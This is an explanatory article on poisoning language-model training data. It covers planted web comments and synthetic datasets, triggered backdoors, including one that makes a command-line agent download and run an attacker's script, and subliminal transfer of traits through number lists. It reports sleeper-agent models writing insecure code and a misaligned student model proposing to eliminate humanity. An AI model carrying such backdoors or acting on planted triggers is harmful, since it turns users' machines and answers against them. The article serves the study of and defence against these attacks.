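# Data poisoning of language models through published synthetic datasets and planted web content

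## How published data reach a model and what an attacker could do with them

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from trillions of words of example text. Companies and research groups can't write that much themselves, so they gather most of it from the public web, download more from sites where strangers share datasets, and have existing models write some of the rest. An attacker may therefore be able to change how a future model behaves by publishing something that a company later collects, without breaking into the company's computers.

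### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are often only a few characters long, and the developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the resulting model to a sophisticated autocomplete. It has learned grammar and many facts, but given a question, it may continue with more questions rather than an answer.

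Developers then fine-tune the model to answer prompts by training it further on a much smaller dataset, usually of prompts paired with the responses they want. In preference training, they take two or more answers to the same prompt, mark the best one, and train the model to favour similar answers. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward, such as one given for a correct sum.

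Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the relative size of the training stages, because the institute released the data for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material, then a shorter stretch of training on long documents. For the larger version, these three stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. The institute deliberately included instruction examples in the midtraining data, so a published set of prompts and responses can enter a model well before fine-tuning.

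### Why developers use data they did not make

Good prompts with good responses are scarcer than web text because people have to write them or pay others to. To address this shortage, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, turned ordinary web documents into billions of synthetic question-and-answer pairs, meaning that a model wrote them instead of a person. They released their resources on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a public synthetic corpus built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles that can be used for a model's entire training. Other developers do use public datasets. For example, *Instella* (2025) describes an open model whose developers fine-tuned it partly on publicly available instruction datasets.

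Much of this is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Typically the teacher answers many prompts and the developers fine-tune the student on the answers, which is a cheap way to get a small model with some of a large one's skill. Anyone who trains on a downloaded synthetic dataset is distilling from whichever model wrote it, even if they don't know which model that was. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) notes that it is unclear which of a teacher's other properties pass to the student along with the skill.

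The largest companies also use outside data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, along with datasets that third parties posted in public repositories and synthetic text from OpenAI's and other companies' models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face. Neither document identifies the smaller datasets, so an outsider who learned that a particular small dataset was poisoned could not tell from these summaries whether either model was trained on it.

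### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. In one of its two main forms, the attacker gives the model a general bias. Suppose a group of hobbyists publishes 20,000 cooking questions with sensible answers, and one contributor sells rosemary. That contributor could add rosemary to the answers a little more often than a cook would, and a model trained on the set would then suggest rosemary too often to every user.

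Or the contributor could leave nearly all the answers alone and add rosemary only where the question mentions a copper pan. A model trained on this version gives ordinary advice unless someone mentions a copper pan, in which case it recommends rosemary. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the copper pan.

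Backdoors appeal to attackers because they are hard to find by testing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who wants the model to stay normal and capable whenever the trigger is absent, and they point out that typical evaluations can miss such an attack. A tester who asked a thousand cooking questions, none of them about copper pans, would see nothing wrong. Researchers who plant backdoors themselves know the trigger, so they can measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the intended behaviour. Here, that is the share of copper-pan questions whose answers mention rosemary. To interpret this rate, they also need to know how often answers to other questions mention rosemary.

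### What ordinary filters catch

Developers clean their data before training, mostly to remove rubbish and harmful or unlawful content. Keyword rules are the simplest tool. OpenAI mentions them along with hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, and classifiers, small models that sort text into categories. Developers also apply cruder rules to web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the public Olmo 3 pipeline, which drops pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are the wrong length, or contain too many symbols or too much repetition, as well as pages that a language detector does not classify as English.

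Toxicity filters score text for content such as insults and threats. *Apertus* (2025), on an open multilingual model, reports removing the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a tool for fine-tuning data that uses two toxicity thresholds. In its example settings, the tool keeps samples that score below 0.1, removes those above 0.5, and can use a language model to judge the rest.

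Other filters compute a text's perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts it, and discard the outliers, which tends to remove gibberish and random characters. A developer can also ask a language model to judge the quality of each text, but *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) warns that this is slow for pretraining-sized collections. Developers therefore usually have a large model label a sample for quality, then train a small, fast classifier on the labels. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score with such a classifier enough to pass the filter.

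The rosemary dataset would pass all of these filters. It contains no banned words or toxic content, and its sentences are fluent, so their perplexity is ordinary. A model acting as judge would correctly approve an answer that suggests rosemary with potatoes. Each record is fine on its own. The poison is a pattern across records, so a filter that checks them one at a time can't find it. Someone who already suspected rosemary could count how often it appears alongside copper pans, but they would have to know to look for that pairing.

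When Graf and colleagues replaced real comments on web pages with poisoned ones, 5.5% of the pages whose comments had survived text extraction also survived filtering, compared with 7.2% with the original comments, a difference they do not consider significant. The filters removed over 90% of these pages in both cases. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested text from Poison Fountain, a project that feeds deliberately corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. Three public filtering pipelines let through 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it. The text had a lower median perplexity than ordinary filtered web text, so removing high-perplexity text is a poor way to catch it. The 0.1% result is encouraging, but an attacker can run the public filters privately and revise the text until it passes.

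### Hollinsworth's attack

The rosemary seller still has to include the word "rosemary" in the data. In April 2026, Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, described an attack that might work without any such mention. Hollinsworth had reviewed a paper for *Nature* on subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data unrelated in meaning to that trait. In the paper's best-known experiment, students trained only on number sequences acquired their teacher's preference for owls.

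The attack, as Hollinsworth set it out in an email quoted in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, goes like this. Fine-tune a model so that it has some malicious hidden goal. Use that model to write fine-tuning data that other people would find useful. Publish the data, and wait. Anyone who fine-tunes the same base model on them may train the goal into their own model. (A base model is the one from which a teacher or student was made.)

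The plan takes little effort, since the attacker writes no suspicious text and doesn't have to approach a victim. The data spread because they are useful. Developers would download a maths dataset with correct solutions, and any who checked the solutions would find no errors.

How serious this is depends largely on whether the teacher and student must share a base model. Nature Asia also reports that subliminal learning occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. If that holds in general, the attacker has to guess which model the victims will start from, and a developer can get some protection by training on data from an unrelated model. The guess may not be hard, since many people who fine-tune openly released models choose from a few popular families. The condition also may not hold in general. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a modified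 version of the attack that works regardless of which model wrote the data and which one is trained on them.

Hollinsworth described this as a possibility and did not report that anyone had done it. Hollinsworth thought accidents were more likely than misuse at the largest companies, because a model with an unnoticed fault could pass it on through the data it generates for its successor. OpenAI used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, among others, to generate synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. But it also states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tune of an earlier model, which should make the transfer less likely under Hollinsworth's condition.

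### Where poison can enter

**A released dataset.** The attacker must control at least some of the records and make the dataset attractive enough for people to download. The attacker need not know who will use it, what they will mix it with, or how they will train. In Hollinsworth's version, the attacker must also guess the base model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that attacks on the later stages of training require access that ordinary web users lack. That is fair for a company's private fine-tuning data, where an attacker might have to become one of the outside contractors who supply examples, but too strong for developers who fine-tune on whatever is popular on Hugging Face.

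To poison pretraining data through the web, an attacker must control some text on pages that crawlers visit. One way is to own the pages. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. An attacker can also post comments on someone else's site. The attacker does not need to know which pages a developer will collect, because planting text on many pages makes it more likely that some will be included.

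Graf and colleagues worked out how much volume. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 crawled pages. When they inserted poisoned comments into saved copies, 71.9% came through the step that extracts plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. Multiplied together, the chance that a page picked at random ends up carrying the poison into the training data is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

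or 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final collection, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a simple backdoor, would have to try a little under 200,000 pages. That is within reach of automated posting. The real number is probably higher, because the 3.4% covers every page with detected comments, and on some of those sites a login or a moderator would stand in the way.

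**An attacker can plant a page or search result for an agent to read.** An agent is a model that acts, for instance by clicking through websites or calling other software. Developers often train one by recording what a capable teacher agent sees and does, then fine-tuning a student on the recordings. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Malice in Agentland* that this lets an attacker poison the training data without ever touching the dataset. The attacker plants a page containing a trigger and hidden instructions. When the teacher visits the page and obeys, the recording of its bad action goes into the training set and teaches the student to connect the trigger with the action. The attacker must control something the teacher will come across, such as a page, a tool's output or an online service. The attacker must also know what form the agent's observations take and which actions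 it can perform, since an invalid action would teach the student nothing useful to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights or the details of the training run.

### One bad answer or a changed model

Planted pages can also do harm without being used in training. If the rosemary seller's blog reaches the top of the search results, a chatbot that searches the web may read it and recommend rosemary. The model itself has not changed, so the blog affects only answers to questions whose search results include it, and the problem ends when the blog drops out of the results. NIST separates control over training data from control over the material a model reads while in use. When that material contains instructions that the model follows, the attack is called an indirect prompt injection.

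If a developer collects the same blog for pretraining, or trains a student on a record of the chatbot's answer, the preference can become part of the model. Deleting the blog then no longer helps, and the model can repeat the advice in conversations that involve no search. Boisvert and colleagues use this persistence to distinguish a poisoned agent from one that a web page fooled once.

If a chatbot repeats a planted claim, an investigator can start by asking the question again with web search switched off. If the claim persists, the model probably learned it in training. If it disappears, the search results were the likely source, although a backdoored model would also omit the claim whenever the question lacked the trigger.

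## Backdoors planted in web text used for pretraining

Poisoned web text enters a model's training during pretraining, so a backdoor planted this way is useful to an attacker only if it survives the later stages. Early evidence on whether backdoors survive was indirect because pretraining a poisoned model from scratch to test this is expensive.

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, including one that made it write insecure code, and then gave it ordinary safety training on clean data. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. But the fine-tuning took place after pretraining and used a large amount of malicious data, and someone posting on the web has no access to that stage.

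### Poison present from the start

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data, as an attacker planting web content would. They pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens each. The poison, invented chats between a user and an assistant, made up 0.1% of those tokens. They then put the models through clean fine-tuning and preference training.

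The team tried four attacks, each on its own set of models. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to make the model favor one product over another or make a false comparison, such as saying that California is larger than Texas.

The gibberish attack worked best. After all the clean training, some models still answered every triggered prompt with nonsense but behaved like unpoisoned models without the trigger. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their instructions than a hand-written extraction prompt got from clean models. The false beliefs and product preferences also lasted. Unlike the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, the harmful-compliance backdoor did not measurably survive, although the trigger often made the models poisoned with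 it incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which saw about 5% of the usual training data, were too weak to learn such a complicated pattern.

They counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. This is a low bar, so the finding that three of the four attacks persisted is weaker than it sounds. They tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack, which still worked when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens.

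### The 250-document study

Even 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens of poison, and the amount grows with the corpus. Souly and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs on half and double the data.

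Each model was tested on 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, by comparing the perplexity of its continuations. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents failed to implant the backdoor.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The smallest model's standard corpus had 12 billion tokens and the largest model's had 260 billion, which gives shares of

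$$\frac{420{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

In the study, 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the small corpus and the large one. If the attack required a constant share of the corpus, the large one would have needed about 5,400. The difference is greater for Olmo 3, whose corpus has 5.9 trillion tokens, where a constant share would mean about 123,000 documents. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker would have to try about 95 million pages to get that many documents included, but fewer than 200,000 to get 250 included. This is an extrapolation, since the study's largest corpus was less than one-twentieth the size of Olmo 3's.

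Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other experiments. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an older open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, not on their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, between 50 and 90 poisoned samples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

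The study doesn't show whether such backdoors would survive into a finished product. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They also put the German-switching Pythia model through simulated safety training, using 2,000 German questions answered in English, and the backdoor almost vanished. However, those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and developers who don't know what an attacker has planted can't target their training as precisely.

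Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the finding extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting text into a training set, and that an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

### A backdoor that runs commands

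In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the training that follows pretraining. Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, who had each worked on at least one of the two earlier pretraining studies, are among its authors. The attack targeted a command-line agent, a model that turns a request in ordinary English into a command for the user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker could replace that script at any time without changing the model again. Boisvert and colleagues had already put backdoors into agents through recorded demonstrations, but this attack poisoned only the pretraining text.

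The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family. They pretrained every model from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, with poisoned text making up 0.1% of the total. They then fine-tuned the models on about 150,000 clean examples, applied preference training for safety, and used reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

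They wrote the poisoned documents in two ways. Some were invented transcripts in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note describing a routine software fix. The technical prose worked far better, although it looks less suspicious. The team's explanation is that clean fine-tuning replaces a habit of responding but not what the model has learned as fact.

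They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company, which could appear on that company's own machines without the attacker doing anything more. The path trigger worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data.

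These are the results for the prose poison after the final stage of training, averaged over three runs:

| Parameters | Company path, any of 32 answers | Company path, single answer | Rare string, any of 32 answers | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

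The headline figure of about 92% comes from the "any of 32" column. The team drew 32 answers for each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command. They argue that an agent in use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable from the attacker's side, but a user who makes a single request to the largest model has about an even chance of getting the command.

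The choice matters more for the rare string. In one run of the 4-billion-parameter model, 4.0% of answers contained the command. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, about 73% would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 20.0% did. The backdoor evidently works repeatedly on some prompts and hardly ever on the rest, so an attacker can't rely on repetition alone. Results also varied widely between training runs. With the company path, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models scored between 24.4% and 83.5%.

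False activations were rare. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models never produced the command after any stage of later training. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string test prompts, at most 0.06% of their answers contained the command, and at most 1.0% of prompts led to it in at least one of 32 answers. Unpoisoned models never produced it. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability, so those tests would not have exposed the poisoning.

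The team reports no test of the path-triggered models on the same setup requests with an unrelated path, so the false-activation rate for setup requests is unknown. The company-path prompts were requests to set something up, and the example in the paper asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural answer. The team excluded download and installation requests from the rare-string prompts. Some of the large difference between the two triggers may therefore come from the kind of request.

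The lowest dose with any effect was 0.0005% of the tokens, or 2,500 documents. At that dose, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of rare-string prompts by the any-of-32 count, and on none without the trigger. In single answers the rate was 0.07%. The result comes from one training run, and a dose 20 times higher gave only 0.8%, so it suggests that the backdoor can survive at such doses but doesn't reliably show how often it would work.

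### Does the number or the share matter?

Most of these experiments cannot distinguish the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, as did the main runs of *Agentic Backdoors*, so a given share was always the same amount of poison. Souly and colleagues varied the size of the corpus, and their results are the best evidence that the number matters. However, Draganov and colleagues' attack on fine-tuning data depends on the poisoned share.

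*Agentic Backdoors* also reports smaller runs on corpora of different sizes. In all five runs with 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely. This result is hard to compare with the earlier 250-document finding because the documents were much shorter. They totaled about 50,000 tokens in the 100-billion-token corpus, against 420,000 in the earlier study. The 2,500 documents that produced the 1.4% result are a fairer comparison, since they held about 500,000 tokens. A similar amount of poison made models of every size produce gibberish in the earlier study, but it barely affected an agent that had to write a specific command after extensive clean training. The behavior the attacker wants and the amount of clean training that follows seem to matter more here than the number of poisoned documents or tokens.

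Three runs with the rare string used 50,000 poisoned documents each. The success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, where these documents made up 0.07% of the corpus, 20.8% for the middle one, where they made up 0.025%, and 0.8% for the largest, where they made up 0.01%. The rates aren't similar, as they should be if only the number of documents mattered, and they don't fall steadily as the share falls, as they should if only the share mattered. Model size also varied, and each figure comes from one run, so these results can't show whether the number or the share matters.

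Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share of the corpus constant while the corpus grew with the model, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their poison had no trigger and favoured one brand over a rival. They measured how often a model gave the higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's brand. With poison at 0.001% of the corpus, the shift before fine-tuning grew from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model's corpus contained about 20 times as much poison as the smallest's, so the result fits the idea that the total amount of poison matters, though the larger model may also have learned more from each example.

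After clean fine-tuning, the trend reversed. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept a shift of 7.4 points and the largest only 2.6, whereas in *Agentic Backdoors* the larger models kept more of the backdoor. This difference may be because ordinary chat data weaken a general preference but rarely affect the link between an unusual trigger and a command. The two studies also trained models of mostly different sizes on different later data, so it is uncertain whether either trend extends to the largest commercial models.

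For simple triggered behaviour, the number of poisoned documents is a better guide to whether an attack will succeed than their share of the corpus, though 250 is not a universal threshold. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned samples into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment, the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour. They suggest that the model must be adjusted on poisoned data a certain number of times, which means the document count may be a proxy for the number of adjustments. A few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus would nearly all fall in different batches, so the two counts would be nearly the same.

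### A response absent from the training text

In all these attacks, the trigger or the favoured claim appears somewhere in the data, so a developer who knew what to look for could search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text.

The method relies on how training works. For any piece of text, software can calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make that text more likely. The secret prompt and response have a gradient as well. The team searched for other sequences of tokens whose combined gradient pointed as nearly as possible the same way, by maximising

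$$\cos\left(\nabla L_{\text{secret}},\ \sum_i \nabla L_{\text{poison},i}\right).$$

Each $\nabla L$ is a gradient, and the cosine equals 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on the substitute texts then changes the model in roughly the same way as training on the secret would. The team found these texts using one trained model, added them to a corpus, and trained a new model from a different starting point. The new model learned the secret too, and texts crafted on a model of one size worked on models of other sizes.

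Their purpose was to trace the use of data. Suppose someone publishes a dataset containing such texts and later suspects that a company trained on it. The publisher enters the secret prompt and checks whether the tokens of the secret response are among the model's most likely next tokens. The response is a random sequence from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so for a model that never saw the dataset, the chance that any one of them is among its top 20 guesses is 20 in 49,136. For all five tokens of a response, the chance is

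$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^5 \approx 10^{-17}.$$

For a 1.4-billion-parameter model with four secrets, the calculated chance of a false match was about $10^{-55}$, even though poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not weaken the signal. Smaller models learned the secrets less well. Only 20% of the response tokens were among the 135-million-parameter model's top 20 guesses.

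Three limitations make this method less worrying as an attack. The substitute texts are gibberish, and Bouaziz and colleagues show that a quality classifier or a perplexity filter can remove them. The secrets were random tokens, not harmful instructions, and the models had not undergone the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. To use the method for tracing, the publisher must add the texts before releasing the dataset and needs access to the suspected model's most likely next tokens, which some commercial services provide. Calculating the exact odds also requires the publisher to know how that model splits text into tokens.

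### Harmless poison in released models

The pretraining experiments above all used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check whether these survive. The Apertus developers planted harmless poison in their open multilingual model to study whether a small dose would last through realistic later training. *Apertus* reports that they put 50 invented conversations into the pretraining data, each of them twice. They chose benign behaviours that later training could easily overwrite, and added nothing afterwards to reinforce them.

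The dose is small. Fifty conversations are each shown twice, for 100 exposures, and 100 documents were too few in the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues. A backdoor that worked at this dose would therefore be a serious warning, but a failure would reveal little about what an attacker could do with several hundred documents. *Gaperon* (2025), on a family of English and French models, describes a similar test with two triggers, one to switch the model from English to French and one to switch it to German. The models' developers measured how often each model switched, and they intend the models to be used for research on detecting and removing poison.

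## Number sequences that pass on a teacher's traits

Bouaziz and colleagues had to search for texts that would push a model towards their secret, but in subliminal learning the teacher model generates such texts without a search. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025 and published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in April 2026.

### The owl experiment

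The team started with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. They turned it into a teacher with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it to love owls. They asked this teacher to continue short lists of numbers and filtered out any answer that broke a strict format, leaving only numbers. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl prompt, on the lists. They asked this student to name its favourite animal, wording the question 50 different ways.

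Nature Asia reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The second student serves as a control because fine-tuning on number lists might by itself have changed the model's answers.

The effect also appeared when the team fine-tuned, rather than prompted, the teacher to prefer an animal, and when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In the discussion under their announcement, Cloud and colleagues say that they couldn't transmit "wealth seeking behavior", and that a student trained on numbers from a teacher that prefers owls might start to favour other birds too.

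### A misaligned teacher

To test a more serious trait, the team needed a misaligned teacher, meaning a model that gives harmful answers its developers would not want. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had described a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become harmful in conversations unrelated to code. The team used this effect to create a teacher by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. The teacher wrote number lists, and the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the team kept only correct solutions with harmless-looking reasoning.

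Students of this teacher gave misaligned answers, while students trained on reasoning from aligned teachers did not. Live Science reports that one student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity.

These alarming answers don't show how much control an attacker would have. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, describe the misalignment passed to students this way as diffuse and its effects as modest. The student gets worse in general rather than acquiring a particular goal. This would be more useful to an attacker who wants to damage a model than to one who wants it to promote a company or leak passwords.

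### Did related content survive the filter?

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suggests that the team may not have removed everything in the data that was meaningfully related to the traits. Alex Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't match them to traits better than chance. The team had also tried language models as classifiers, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves, but none of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

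Failing to find a clue in the numbers doesn't prove that there is none. Better evidence is that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the lists contained something recognisably related to owls, such as wingspans, a different competent model should have been able to learn from it too.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud's team randomly shuffled a teacher's numbers across its answers, which kept every number but destroyed their order and their connection with the prompts. Transfer to GPT-4.1 nano dropped sharply. A few suggestive numbers that slipped past the filter would have survived the shuffle, so this result also makes Hickok's objection look weak for the number lists. The objection has more force for code and written reasoning, where a related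 idea could go unnoticed in many more places.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. Suppose a developer makes the teacher by a single small training step that lowers some loss $L$, a measure of error, for example on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl". If $\theta_0$ stands for the starting parameters and $\varepsilon$ for the size of the step, the teacher's parameters are

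$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \varepsilon \nabla L(\theta_0).$$

The student starts from the same $\theta_0$ and takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. These can be any inputs at all, including requests for numbers. The theorem states that the student's error on the owl sentence falls as well,

$$L(\theta_S) < L(\theta_0),$$

unless the two steps happen to be exactly at right angles.

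The reason is easiest to see if squared error measures how well the student matches the teacher. Call the teacher's step $\Delta_T$, and let $J$ be a table showing how much each output on the chosen inputs changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, and the student's step to close that gap is $\Delta_S = \alpha J^\top J \Delta_T$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Multiplying the two steps together shows whether they point the same way:

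$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \alpha \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher. If the student had started from other parameters, its table would differ from the teacher's, so the product would no longer be a square and could have either sign.

The theorem guarantees a direction but not a useful amount of movement. The quantity $J\Delta_T$ is the change that the owl training made to the teacher's number-writing, and if it is tiny, so is the transfer. One commenter on the announcement objected that the theorem allows what most people would have expected, a student that moves almost at right angles to the owl preference. A team member agreed that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone, but argued that ruling out movement in the wrong direction was still informative.

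Real training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. Training takes many steps, and the student usually learns from the numbers the teacher wrote, not from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible number. Filtering changes the data further. In the owl experiment, the prompted teacher had the same parameters as the student, so the teacher had taken no training step for the theorem to apply to.

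In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the argument holds over many training steps. They used a small digit classifier that Cloud and colleagues had introduced, which has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified digits with about 55% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

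Over 100 runs, the step that improved the student's imitation and the step that would have improved its digit reading were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But the overlap was positive on 78% of the steps, and its effect accumulated over training. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, digit-reading accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well. The theorem's mechanism therefore causes the transfer in this classifier, but a language model that learns from filtered samples is a much more complicated case.

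### Students with a different base model

According to the 2025 announcement, the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o appeared to be an exception, but the team thought OpenAI had probably trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), loosens the condition to "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

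In some small models, traits pass from teacher to student even when the looser condition isn't met. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment with Pythia and OLMo models, which come in versions that differ in controlled ways. Some versions began pretraining from the same random parameters but saw the data in a different order, while others had both different starting parameters and a different data order. The team trained many students with different settings and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The table gives the share of students that passed this test and, among them, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

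| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is usually weak. There were outliers, including a student that shared neither starting parameters nor data order with its teacher and gained 61 points. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, which a developer would probably notice. These models had 160 million to about a billion parameters, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours. Using an unrelated base model therefore still gives a developer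 a good deal of protection against number lists, though not against Draganov and colleagues' attack.

### How a number could carry an owl

One early explanation, proposed by Zur and colleagues in 2025, is token entanglement. A model's last layer has to score every token in its vocabulary using far fewer internal values than there are tokens, so it can't set all the scores independently. Raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, which may include particular numbers. A teacher that favors owls would write those numbers slightly more often than other models would, and a student that learned to do the same would also raise its score for "owl".

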